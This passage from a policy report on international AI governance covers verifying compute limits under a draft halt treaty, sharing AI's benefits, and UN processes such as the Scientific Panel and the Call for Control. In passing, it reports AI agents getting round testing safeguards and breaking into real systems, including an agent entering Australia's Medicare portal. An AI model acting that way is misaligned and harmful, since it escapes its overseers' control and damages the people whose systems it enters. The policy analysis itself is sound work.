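Under the draft, each state would then register its clusters, update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips. A declaration is not proof of compliance, but it makes other evidence easier to interpret. Any undeclared cluster that inspectors found would be a violation, whatever its owner was using it for.

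Inspectors could start soon after an agreement by counting the chips and installing cameras to check that none are removed. The International Atomic Energy Agency already monitors nuclear sites in a similar way, with more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines each of the agency's tools as a guide to what might work for AI. Inspection is more intrusive when AI chips share a building with something secret, so Harack and colleagues advise governments to keep AI facilities away from advanced military hardware now, before inspections are needed.

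### Checking what the chips were doing

A camera can show that a chip is still in its rack, but not whether the chip is answering customers' questions or training a forbidden model. Inspectors could find out by reading the code and data, but no government would let a rival do that on its intelligence agency's computers.

Harack and colleagues describe a way round this:

1. Equipment in the data centre records a short code, like a fingerprint, for each program, model and set of data that the chips handle. The fingerprint doesn't reveal the contents.
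2. The owner sends the originals, in encrypted form, to a neutral data centre that both governments have built and both guard.
3. Computers there confirm that the originals match the fingerprints and check whether the work followed the rules.
4. Only the result leaves the building.

The fingerprints could come from security features that some AI chips already have, or from new devices on the cables between chips. Harack and colleagues think engineers might design, build and install devices outside the chips in as little as several months, whereas new features inside the chips would take years to spread. In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) remains optimistic that such tools can check compliance without exposing secrets. Baker and colleagues also found plausible answers to every problem they identified, but they warn that states could probably evade the technical methods until much more research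 is done.

The owner also has to show that the declared work accounts for nearly all of the chips' time. One H100 would need about 280,000 hours to perform 10²⁴ operations. A data centre with 1,000 of them has about 8.8 million chip-hours a year, so its owner would have to account for 97% of them to rule out a forbidden training run of that size. With 100,000 chips, the owner would have to account for 99.97%, so even a very small error could hide an entire training run.

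Inspectors could avoid much of this accounting with a cruder method, which is to limit the connections between groups of chips. Training a model across many chips requires them to exchange far more data than running one does, so each group could still run existing models but couldn't easily join a large training run. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only minor changes to existing technology and no access to anyone's code. The method would stop working if developers learned to train well over slow connections.

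Until better verification tools exist, the MIRI draft relies on inspectors who stay at the site. If the inspectors can't tell what the chips are doing, the owner must switch the chips off. This makes a halt easier to verify than most milder rules, since a chip without power isn't training anything, but it makes the agreement more expensive in its early years.

Insiders can reveal a secret project that technical monitoring misses. If each person who knows about the project has an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does so is about 10% with ten people and more than 99% with 500. In practice, the people running such a project would choose loyal staff and frighten them, so the draft offers whistleblowers and their families asylum. Even so, insiders are a much better safeguard against large projects than small ones.

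Baker and colleagues recommend using six methods at once: security features in the chips, devices that monitor network traffic, sensors that measure quantities such as power use, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. If just three of these methods each had an independent 50% chance of detecting a violation, at least one would detect it about 88% of the time. That figure would be lower if a state that could evade one method were also better at evading the others, which is possible.

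These reports mostly agree that states could check limits on large data centres after a few years of serious work, but couldn't do it well today. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be in a larger field, because some of the same people worked on several of the reports. Aaron Scher helped write MIRI's treaty, MIRI's verification report and the Oxford report by Harack and colleagues, and Miles Brundage helped write both the Oxford and RAND reports. The case for verification so far consists mainly of designs, and the most useful next evidence would come from trials in which skilled attackers try to defeat them.

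### Whether the limits would last

The limits would weaken quickly if algorithms kept improving threefold a year. After two and a half years, a single H100 could do work that required 16 at the start. Governments would have to monitor smaller and smaller computers, eventually including those in people's homes.

Scher and his colleagues accept this argument and give it as their main reason for restricting research. If the restrictions reduced the improvement to a hypothetical 20% a year, one chip would take about fifteen years to be able to do the work of 16. They estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical, so governments could interview and keep track of many of the most important people. But they admit that a few researchers with ordinary computers, working on a different approach to AI, might escape notice. Progress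 can also be sudden. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone brought about as much progress as two years of normal improvement.

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues lets companies keep running existing models, partly because those of August 2025 didn't seem capable of doing much to advance superintelligence. A treaty signed today would leave more capable models in use. If AI systems can do a large share of AI research, limiting the training of new models isn't enough, and inspectors must also check what existing ones are working on. Scher and colleagues say that this would be harder and might even become impossible. They reply to people who would rather pause later that every year of delay makes the agreement harder to enforce.

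### Whether enforcement could start a war

A treaty that allows members to bomb data centres could cause the kind of conflict it is supposed to prevent. Each member would decide for itself whether the evidence justified an attack, and the council would review the attack only afterwards. Since the council acts by consensus, the United States or China could veto any finding against itself.

Scher and colleagues reply that states already use force against weapons programmes they fear, and that clear rules would deter violators and limit abuse. They cite the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's uranium centrifuges and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. But Iran had no nuclear weapons with which to respond. The agreement's promise not to retaliate also binds only members, not a nuclear-armed country outside it. Their argument is strongest for disputes between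 members, who would at least have agreed in advance which projects were forbidden.

### Whether governments would abuse the surveillance

Governments that track chips, read training code, interview scientists and monitor where they work would gain powers they could use against critics or competitors. Scher and colleagues answer that the alternative is worse, because if a private company builds superintelligence and keeps control of it, between one and ten people could hold the most powerful technology in history. They also suggest safeguards, such as giving officials narrow powers and requiring several countries to control the system together.

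This is a good answer for people who expect superintelligence soon, but those who think it is far away would be accepting real surveillance to prevent a tyranny they don't expect.

Baker and colleagues suggest other safeguards, including methods that keep data confidential and a rule that several parties must approve any enforcement. Their most important protection is to monitor only very large operations that use thousands of chips for months. The MIRI draft can't offer this protection because it covers clusters of more than 16 chips. A higher limit would spare university laboratories and small companies but leave more room for secret projects. Governments could set the limit higher if they were better at preventing algorithmic progress, but that also requires surveillance.

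### What a halt would give up

Supporters of a shorter pause argue that AI systems could soon do most of the safety research themselves, so a long halt would sacrifice decades of benefits for little gain. Scher and colleagues respond that the first systems able to help may not be good enough to solve the safety problem, while more capable ones would be more dangerous to build. They accept that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but prefer an agreement that can last for decades because leaders could end it early if the problem turned out to be easy.

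The halt might be harder to end than that reply implies. Both founding members would have to agree to lift the limits, and one that was behind in AI might prefer to keep them. The commentary suggests strict conditions for ending the halt, including years of success in making AI safe and a consensus that the methods work.

Scher and colleagues also argue that a 10% chance of extinction would be unacceptable in any other industry. This is a strong reason to make sacrifices to reduce the risk, but gaps in verification make it uncertain how much of the risk a halt would remove.

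The losses would be smaller than under a ban on all AI. People could keep using today's models, and researchers could keep building narrow systems for medicine and science. The technical body could allow some of these systems to exceed the training limit, but the United States and China could each veto the exception. A country that wanted to train a medical model above the limit would therefore depend on both of them not to block it.

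## How an agreement could share the benefits of AI

Most countries have no frontier AI developer. If they joined an agreement to limit or halt development, they would give up any benefits the restricted systems might have brought, and they might also have to let inspectors into their data centres. They could reasonably want something in return. Benefit sharing means giving other countries AI access, computing power, skills or income they would not otherwise get.

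### Fairness and inducement

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives fairness as one of two reasons for sharing: everybody bears some of the risk from AI, so everybody should get some of the benefit. People in Malawi have no say in how much risk a Californian company takes, but a global catastrophe would kill them too. Cass-Beggs and colleagues think this probably makes sharing a moral imperative. *Democratising AI* (2023) argues that sharing the profits would also be fair because it would acknowledge the centuries of human work that models learn from.

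The other reason to share benefits is that a government may join an agreement and keep to it if it would lose something valuable by leaving. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes such a bargain, led by the United States and its allies, which control most of the supply chain for AI chips. Members would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits, and keep advanced chips and dangerous models away from non-members. The shared benefits would compensate members for the burden of the rules.

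Who should receive the benefits depends on whether the aim is fairness or persuading states to cooperate. For fairness, most of the help should go to the poorest people, such as the nearly 700 million who live in extreme poverty. To persuade states, it should go to those that could build frontier AI, supply chips or host large data centres, so the United Arab Emirates would get a lot and Malawi almost nothing. The aim also affects whether benefits should depend on compliance. It would be unfair to cut off a poor farmer because her government had failed an inspection, but a benefit that a state keeps after cheating gives it no reason to comply.

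O'Keefe's plan directs benefits especially to poorer countries, but only if they join the agreement. An agreement could instead provide some help unconditionally and reserve the rest for members.

An inducement also has to be better than what a state can get elsewhere. O'Keefe notes that China may offer technological aid with fewer conditions. Suppose joining costs a country $100 million a year and brings benefits worth $300 million, but China would give it $250 million if it stayed out. The country would do better to stay out, because joining would leave it with a net gain of only $200 million.

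### What could be shared

Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, examine the main instruments in detail.

| What is shared | Who would pay | Who would receive it | Likely terms | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to models | Developers, through lower prices, or governments, through subsidies | People and businesses with internet access | Rules on use, and usually a right to cut off access | Misuse, and dependence on the provider |
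| Computing power | Governments, cloud companies or a joint fund | Researchers and local developers | Limits on what they may train | Idle chips, or secret training of dangerous models |
| Training and testing capacity | Governments, foundations and companies | Engineers, universities and regulators | Few | Trained people emigrate |
| Income | Companies, by pledge, or taxpayers | Governments or individuals | Depends on the donor | Donors don't pay, or officials misuse the money |
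| Ownership shares | Whoever buys or donates the shares | Governments, or a fund that pays their citizens | The company law of the host country | The shares lose value, or the host government changes the rules |

### Access to models

In January 2025, a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month everywhere, which was at least a fifth of average income in low-income countries. Dennis and colleagues suggest charging less in poorer countries, as Netflix does, although people in richer countries might disguise their location to pay less. No leading developer did this at the time, but OpenAI began selling a cheaper plan in India later that year.

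Markets may spread much of AI's benefit on their own. AI prices have been falling quickly, and people in more than 150 countries have downloaded Meta's open-weight Llama 2 model. But lower prices don't help people who lack electricity or internet access. About a third of the world's population has no reliable internet access, and only 37% of people in Sub-Saharan Africa were online in 2023.

Models also work much better in some languages than in others. Leading speech-recognition systems had error rates below 6% in English and above 60% in Yoruba, a West African language, according to Gulf News' *AI investment boom leaves social impact behind*. Ho and colleagues propose an international body that would buy or develop AI systems for people the market serves badly. Such a body would help Yoruba speakers more than discounts on models that work poorly in their language.

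### Computing power

In *AI will not scale globally without new capacity infrastructure*, Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, and Vilas Dhar compare two engineers working on the same forecasts for West African farmers. The one in London can try a new version every thirty minutes, while the one in Lagos may wait days. Gill and Dhar want countries to pool their graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most AI. India has offered its developers 38,000 GPUs at subsidised rates, but these don't help a researcher in Ghana unless the two countries agree on who may use them and how. Particle physicists solved a similar problem with a grid that connects 170 computing centres in 42 countries.

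A donor can provide chips or pay for access to them through the cloud. Cloud access is easier to adjust, and the provider can check whether somebody appears to be training a forbidden model. Owning chips gives a country more independence, but it can keep them if it leaves the agreement. O'Keefe warns that a state could defect and "walk away with shared assets", including models and chips.

Computing power is also of little use without engineers, data and electricity. A fund that bought only chips might leave many of them idle.

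### Training and testing capacity

Bąk, Sarin and Mak (2026) argue in *The World Doesn't Need Another UN AI Declaration. It Needs Architecture* that training should be the foundation of AI governance. They say countries need regulators who can evaluate a frontier model, officials who can check one before buying it, and judges who can decide disputes about it. Goldberg quotes Gill in *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation* as saying that AI risks "do not arise only at the frontier", but also wherever people use AI without adequate safeguards or an understanding of local conditions.

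This kind of help is fair, and it gives poorer countries a reason to join. It lets them judge for themselves whether a system is safe, and the results are useful to everyone. For example, a tester in Nigeria might discover that a model refuses dangerous requests in English but answers them in Yoruba. Teaching people to test systems also does little to spread dangerous abilities. The main difficulty is keeping trained people in the country. In 2022, reportedly only a fifth of AI researchers trained in India stayed there, so training programmes need to create jobs as well.

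### Income and the Windfall Clause

Money is more flexible than chips or subscriptions, because people can spend it on clinics or roads if they need those more than AI. Governments could tax AI profits and increase foreign aid. But the UN has long asked rich countries to give 0.7% of national income, and in 2023 only five of 31 OECD countries gave more than that.

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) instead proposes that companies each make a binding promise to donate part of any future profits so large that only a transformative breakthrough in AI could produce them. The donation rates would work like income tax brackets, with each bracket set by the company's profit as a share of world output.

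| Part of the company's annual profit, as a share of world output | Share of that part it donates |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Nothing |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

In the paper's example, a company makes a profit of $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion, both in 2010 dollars. The company owes nothing on the first $268 billion. It owes 1% of the next $2,412 billion, or $24.12 billion, and 20% of the remaining $2,320 billion, or $464 billion. The total is $488.12 billion, just under a tenth of its profit. Divided equally among ten billion people, that would be about $49 each.

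The promise costs a company little when it is made, because such profits are unlikely and would come far in the future. For a company with a 1% chance of earning them, O'Keefe and colleagues put the expected cost in 2019 at about $650 million, though their stated discount rate of 10% gives closer to $1 billion. The low expected cost should also make the promise legal, since American courts judge a corporate decision by what directors could expect at the time.

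The clause would raise very little at today's profits. With world output at about $120 trillion, a company that made $200 billion would owe $800 million. The brackets apply to each company separately, so if ten companies shared the $5 trillion equally, they would owe about $23 billion in total instead of $488 billion. The clause would therefore share much more of the gains of one dominant company than of a competitive industry, even one concentrated in two countries.

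O'Keefe and colleagues accept that taxation might be better overall, but argue that a clause needs the consent of one company rather than a political majority, and can send money abroad more easily. They also worry that companies would find ways round it. Cass-Beggs and colleagues argue that people are more likely to accept and honour such commitments if they make them before the gains arrive. But a promise that a company can rewrite may not last until there is a windfall to share. OpenAI, for example, originally capped its investors' returns and promised anything above the cap to its nonprofit parent, but it removed the cap when it restructured in 2025.

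### Ownership shares

A public body could instead buy shares in AI companies and their suppliers and distribute the dividends internationally. Dennis and colleagues point out that these shares would probably be worth most if AI disrupted economies most, so they would work as a kind of insurance. Recipients would also have a claim on profits that didn't depend on a company's generosity.

But somebody has to pay for the shares first. A fund with $3 billion could buy only 0.3% of a company worth $1 trillion. Poor countries that borrowed to invest would be worse off than before if AI companies then lost most of their value. Donated shares or membership of a jointly owned development project would avoid this problem, but both require the present owners to give something up.

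### What is on the table

UN Secretary-General António Guterres has proposed a Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building. The target is about $3 billion in initial pledges, according to the German newspaper Berliner Zeitung. The closing declaration of a UN summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, in November 2026 named no donors and contained no firm financial commitments.

Participants in Bridgetown also proposed regional pools of GPUs, which would give every country a basic level of computing power. Governments, businesses and philanthropists would provide them jointly, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The pools are still a proposal, but a UN-supported network of 27 centres of excellence already exists in five regions, the Emirati news agency WAM (2026) reported.

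By comparison, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026 (Tom's Hardware, 2026, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*). The UN target is about 0.4% of that, or a day and a half of their spending. This comparison shows only how small the fund would be beside the industry, because the companies expect a return on their money and some of their new data centres will serve customers in poorer countries.

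Whether $3 billion is enough depends on what it buys. It is about 75 cents for each of the four billion people in emerging markets. At the 2025 price of roughly $31,000 per H100, it would buy about 96,000 chips, with nothing left for buildings, electricity or staff. It could instead pay 10,000 regulators and testers $30,000 a year for ten years. That would make a large difference to countries that have almost none, which is a good reason to spend the first money on people.

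### Lessons from earlier bargains

The Non-Proliferation Treaty is the best-known exchange of technology for restraint. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them. In return, the treaty's members agreed to cooperate on civilian nuclear technology, and the nuclear powers agreed to pursue disarmament. Nearly every state has joined, but O'Keefe says some people in poorer countries feel the civilian programmes have fallen short of their aims. Funding is part of the problem. The International Atomic Energy Agency's members must contribute to its regular budget, which pays for most inspections, but much of its technical help depends on voluntary contributions.

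Civilian nuclear aid can also help a country build weapons. India, which never joined the treaty, made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Exporting countries then tightened their controls, even on states that had kept their promises. In 2008 the main exporters exempted India from a central part of those controls, so it gained much of what the treaty offered without joining. An AI agreement would need to fund its benefits as reliably as its inspections, and its members would need to withhold those benefits from outsiders.

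The Montreal Protocol's fund is a more encouraging example. It pays the extra costs developing countries face in replacing chemicals that destroy ozone, and rich and developing countries have equal numbers of seats on its governing committee. China and India joined the protocol only after richer members agreed in 1990 to create the fund. Contributions have exceeded $4 billion.

It helped that the costs were fairly easy to measure. An AI fund could similarly pay for inspectors, secure data centres and incident reporting. It would be much harder to agree on compensation for economic growth that a limit on AI might have prevented, because nobody would know how much growth there would have been without the limit.

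Members of the World Health Organization adopted the Pandemic Agreement in May 2025 without finishing its system for sharing benefits. Under that system, countries would quickly share samples and genetic data from dangerous pathogens. In a pandemic, participating manufacturers would aim to give the organisation access to 20% of the vaccines, tests and treatments they produced, including at least 10% of production as donations. Members left the details to an annex, and countries could not sign the agreement until members had adopted the annex. AI negotiators who agreed to share benefits but postponed the terms could face a similar delay.

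Poorer countries had some bargaining power in the Pandemic Agreement negotiations because manufacturers need samples from wherever a disease appears. They have less to withhold in AI. Their markets, data and help in enforcing export controls have some value, but any one small country's contribution is easy to do without. Small countries would therefore have to negotiate as a group or appeal to fairness.

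### How sharing can spread danger

The Montreal fund paid countries to replace products that harmed the ozone layer with safer ones. In AI, though, the most valuable thing a leading state could share might also be the most dangerous. Giving more people access to a powerful model creates more opportunities for misuse, and giving more developers the means to compete could increase the pressure to cut corners on safety. Dennis and colleagues think these harms could outweigh the benefits.

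Sharing technology can narrow the gap between a leader and a follower, which may tempt the follower to join a race it would otherwise have avoided. Sharing income can discourage racing, because the loser still receives part of the proceeds. In the two-state game described earlier, at a 2% risk of catastrophe, racing alone stops being better than joint restraint once the racer has to give its rival about 41% of the prize. The Windfall Clause would transfer less than 10% in the paper's example. Much of the prize may also be military or political power, and a state that had won that power might refuse to pay.

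Sharing money, testing expertise and narrow systems such as crop forecasting carries little danger. Sharing a powerful general model carries more, though a provider that keeps the weights can monitor use and stop it. Sharing advanced chips or downloadable weights is the most dangerous, so regional computing pools would need the same inspections as any other large data centre.

States can also share technology that protects everyone. The United States gives satellite-tracking data to other governments, including China's, to prevent collisions in space. AI that finds software flaws could protect hospitals, but attackers could use it to find the same flaws. Sharing the repaired software would therefore be safer than sharing the AI.

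### Whether safety rules entrench the leaders

Poorer countries have reason to suspect that safety rules will keep them behind. Dennis and colleagues say that the Non-Proliferation Treaty improved security but created lasting inequalities between nuclear and non-nuclear states. They also describe how leading states could create an artificial benefit by restricting a technology that other countries could otherwise have bought, then lifting the restriction in exchange for concessions.

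An American rule from early 2025 shows how much power chip exporters have. It divided the world into close allies with almost no restrictions, countries such as China and Russia that could not buy the chips, and a large group in between, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). The Trump administration abandoned the rule before companies had to comply. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes barring countries without certified regulation from importing advanced chips. A country that can buy chips freely today would lose that freedom under the proposal, even if its supporters called access to chips a benefit of joining.

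The complaint is strongest when rules bind only the countries that are behind. It would be weaker if American and Chinese companies accepted the same limits and inspections as everyone else, although they would still have the best existing models. The complaint also doesn't show that the danger is invented, because a rule can protect everybody and still favour the states that wrote it. Poorer countries may suffer most from AI misuse, since they have fewer resources to respond, so they have their own reasons to want safety rules and a say in them. According to a UN report, 118 countries belonged to none of seven major AI governance initiatives outside the UN.

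A provider's ability to withdraw access is harder to reconcile with a country's independence. It makes sharing safer, but a country whose clinics rely on a foreign model could lose access in an unrelated trade dispute. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, wants buyers, including her own government, to be able to shut down systems they have bought as well. That would protect Barbados from a harmful system, but a provider could still withdraw a useful one. An agreement could require providers to give long notice before withdrawing access, except in an emergency, and let a neutral panel hear appeals.

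### What a slowdown would cost poorer countries

Dennis and colleagues warn that slower progress in frontier AI could delay economic growth and advances in healthcare and education that developing countries particularly need. How much these countries would lose depends on how much of the progress would have reached them.

Suppose someone earns $1,145 a year, the highest average income a country can have and still be classed as low-income. Suppose also that her income would grow by 1% a year with frontier AI and stay the same without it. By the end of a ten-year halt, she would be earning about $120 a year less than she would have been without the halt, and would have lost about $650 in total. Compensating 700 million people for such a loss would cost around $450 billion, or 150 times the target of the UN fund.

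That one percentage point is an invented figure, and the true effect could even be negative. Many poorer countries compete by offering cheap labour, which advanced AI could replace, so a delay might give them time to adapt. The effect also depends on the kind of slowdown. Gill and Dhar argue that the obstacle to AI in poorer countries is now the infrastructure for using models rather than access to them. If they are right, those countries could benefit for years from wider use of existing systems even if frontier training stopped. Malaria and tuberculosis, for example, still kill many people whom existing medicines could have saved.

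The case against a slowdown is stronger for people whose diseases have no good treatment, and for countries that already have the infrastructure to use better systems. A halt would also remove one possible source of compensation, because the Windfall Clause pays out only if AI produces enormous profits. Compensation for people who lost from a halt would have to come from taxes or the profits of existing systems.

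## The route through the United Nations

Poorer countries can bargain over benefits only in a forum where they have a seat, and the United Nations is the one forum that includes nearly every country. Its 193 members have started a gradual process in which scientists assess the evidence and governments discuss it. Common standards may follow, and governments might eventually create an institution to check that countries follow them.

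Every UN member has one vote in the General Assembly and none has a veto, but the Assembly can't force a state to limit AI. The Security Council can impose binding measures, but any of its five permanent members (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States) can veto them. The leading AI companies are American and Chinese, so the two countries that matter most can each veto binding limits on themselves.

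| Step | Where it happens | When | What it produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared evidence | Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | Every year from 2026 | A report and shorter briefs |
| Discussion | Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Geneva in 2026, New York in 2027 | A summary by the two co-chairs |
| Agreement on priorities | Talks between governments, led by the co-chairs of the 2027 Dialogue | Before the review | "Common understandings" |
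| Review | General Assembly | The session that starts in September 2027 | Possibly a decision on the future of both bodies |
| Standards and an institution | Not settled | No date | Not settled |

### The Scientific Panel

The Assembly created the Panel and the Dialogue by consensus on 26 August 2025, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. The founding resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), gives the Panel 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. They must disclose conflicts of interest and can't be UN employees. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation. The Panel has two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country.

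The Panel reviews existing research and publishes one summary report a year, which must be relevant to policy but must not prescribe it. It can also publish briefs on particular topics, and its co-chairs answer questions from the Assembly up to twice a year. The resolution gives the Panel no right to see a company's models, data or incident logs.

The limit on nationality stops any one country from dominating the Panel, but it also means that the United States, which has most of the leading developers, can supply at most 5% of the members. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, has encouraged outside experts, including people from frontier laboratories and safety institutes, to engage with the Panel, according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026). Their involvement could make up for some of the missing expertise, if the companies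 cooperate.

The briefs partly address the worry that official panels are too slow for AI. On 21 September 2026, the Panel published one on misaligned AI agents that describes the attack on Hugging Face only ten weeks earlier. But Hugging Face and OpenAI had already published their own accounts, and without these the Panel would have had little to review.

The Assembly appointed the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, while America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour alongside Russia and China, according to the Egyptian newspaper Shorouk News' report *الموافقة على لجنة أممية لبحث تأثير الذكاء الاصطناعي رغم اعتراض أمريكا*. The American representative, Lauren Lovelace, called the Panel an overreach of the UN's mandate and criticised how the UN had chosen its members. She also said that the United States would not cede authority over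 AI to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence. The Panel only writes reports and has no such authority, so this objection makes more sense as a worry about what might come later.

Neither the Panel nor the Dialogue has a budget of its own. The resolution requires the Secretary-General to support them "within existing resources" and invites voluntary contributions. Members owed the UN's regular budget a record $1.57 billion at the end of 2025, and Guterres warned that the organisation could run out of cash by July 2026, according to the United Nations' *Fifth Committee (Administrative and Budgetary) Approves Five Texts* (2026).

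### The Global Dialogue

The Dialogue is an annual meeting of governments, companies, researchers and campaigners that lasts up to two days. Its subjects include safe AI systems, help for countries that lack computing power and skills, human rights, open-source models, and how to make national rules compatible. The first took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* that it attracted more than 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries. The next is due in New York in 2027, alongside a UN forum on science and technology that usually meets in May.

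Guterres said that 111 of the countries in Geneva had never taken part in a discussion on AI. Their participation is the best evidence that the Dialogue adds something, because they share the risks. But having so many countries present leaves little time for negotiation. If each of the 163 delegations spoke for five minutes, the speeches would take up more than thirteen hours of the two days.

So far, governments have had to agree on very little in the Dialogue, because the co-chairs write the summary themselves. But in 2027, the co-chairs of the second Dialogue must hold talks in which governments agree on "common understandings" about their priorities. These will contribute to a review of the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement in which UN members first promised to create the Panel and the Dialogue. During the review, the Assembly may decide whether the two bodies continue, and it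 could strengthen them.

Both bodies deal only with non-military AI. The UN discusses AI weapons separately and has postponed talks on regulating them until 2028, according to the Russian news report *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (72news.ru, 2026). So even if everything in the table went well, the process would not cover an army's secret attempt to build superintelligence.

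### The Call for Control

Some governments wanted to move faster. On 21 September 2026 Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched a political declaration. Its text, in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), refers to AI systems that had recently got round testing safeguards and broken into real systems. It makes three requests:

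1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and evaluation by independent experts with enough access to judge the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents, and ensure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN members should build on existing arrangements and explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification, and bring states together when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds.

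The Finnish page lists 22 signatories, who are the president of the European Commission and 21 leaders or foreign ministers from 20 countries. The countries are Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Finland's president and prime minister both signed. The Call stayed open to others, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries a day later.

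None of the five states that can veto a Security Council measure (the United States, China, Britain, France and Russia) was among the Call's first signatories. The signatories do have some power of their own. The Netherlands is home to the chip-equipment maker ASML, and the European Commission can enforce the EU's AI Act against foreign companies that sell in the EU. The signatories could do much of what the first two requests involve without waiting for the rest of the UN.

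Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). But the signatories asked UN members only to explore the idea. They didn't say which capabilities would count as a threshold, and Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that governments would still have to negotiate this. The signatories didn't ask for a slowdown either, as The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* notes.

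A duty to meet when a model crosses a threshold could be useful to governments that want to prepare now and halt only after a warning, because they would have agreed beforehand on what counts as a warning. However, someone would have to test the models, and developers would have to share the results.

Matthias Spielkamp, who heads the Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch, thinks this approach is a distraction. In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he argues that a global agreement would take years to negotiate while the companies carried on. He wants the EU and the United States to enforce their existing laws instead, including those against hacking, and to threaten executives with prison and companies with fines in the billions.

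Spielkamp is probably right that enforcement at home would be quicker, but existing laws may not be enough. Nobody seems sure whether OpenAI's agent broke any Australian law when it entered the Medicare portal. His plan also relies on the American government to punish companies it wants to see win. The Call doesn't prevent governments from also enforcing their existing laws.

### The Security Council

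Two days later, on 23 September, the Security Council held its first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of control. France held the Council's presidency that month, and its foreign minister chaired the meeting. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), a commentary from New York University, France argued that AI was making dangerous expertise in cyberattacks, biology and chemistry easier to get, which would make AI a matter of international security. On the same day, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the Medicare breach, which his office had learned of days before the Call appeared with his signature.

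Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Council that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for restrictions and close cooperation on safety. He said the opposing view would help certain major powers keep their technological superiority through monopoly, according to the Russian technology outlet CNews (*Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ*, 2026).

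China's support for global governance does not show that it would accept strong rules, and the United States may not be the only obstacle to them. China risks little by supporting global governance while it expects the Americans to block it. Agreeing to let foreign inspectors check its data centres would be much harder, and Chatham House thinks China would refuse any check that exposed its companies' model weights.

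The Council could still be useful if the two countries agreed. In 2004 it unanimously required every state to pass laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists and other non-state groups. A similar resolution could require every state, including those that had never signed an AI treaty, to license large training runs. The permanent members would find it easiest to agree on rules that mostly burden other states. Such rules would reduce smuggling and secret projects in third countries but would not affect the race between the two leading countries.

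### The Bridgetown summit

The UN and Barbados held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown on 23 November, where Guterres asked UN members to begin discussing a "multilateral AI Risk Management Framework". According to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), a republished UN News story, the framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, safeguards and standards, basic transparency requirements, independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models, and support for countries that can't afford these things.

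This overlaps heavily with the first two requests in the Call. It is easier to accept because it leaves out the more ambitious parts, which are capability thresholds and an institution that can check what states are doing. Even without an institution, a framework could save small countries from inventing their own tests.

Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, agreed that a frontier AI company should have to pay if one of its agents hacked a bank in her country. A Barbadian court would struggle to collect from a company with no assets there, so enforcing such a rule would take help from the company's home government or from larger markets. In a video message, President Emmanuel Macron of France suggested putting pressure on companies by making access to markets conditional on accepting the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security, a separate declaration.

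### A vote that divided supporters of AI safety

Two days after the summit, the Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic questions and includes every UN member, approved a draft resolution on AI governance. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), citing the UN's press release, reports a vote of 79 to 57, with 47 abstentions, on 25 November. Russian accounts give the same votes for and against but 42 abstentions, and Russia's UN mission dates the vote to 24 November.

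| Decision | Date | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Create the Panel and the Dialogue | August 2025 | Consensus | None | None |
| Appoint the Panel's members | February 2026 | 117 | 2 | 2 |
| Approve Russia's draft on supporting both bodies | November 2026 | 79 | 57 | 47 |

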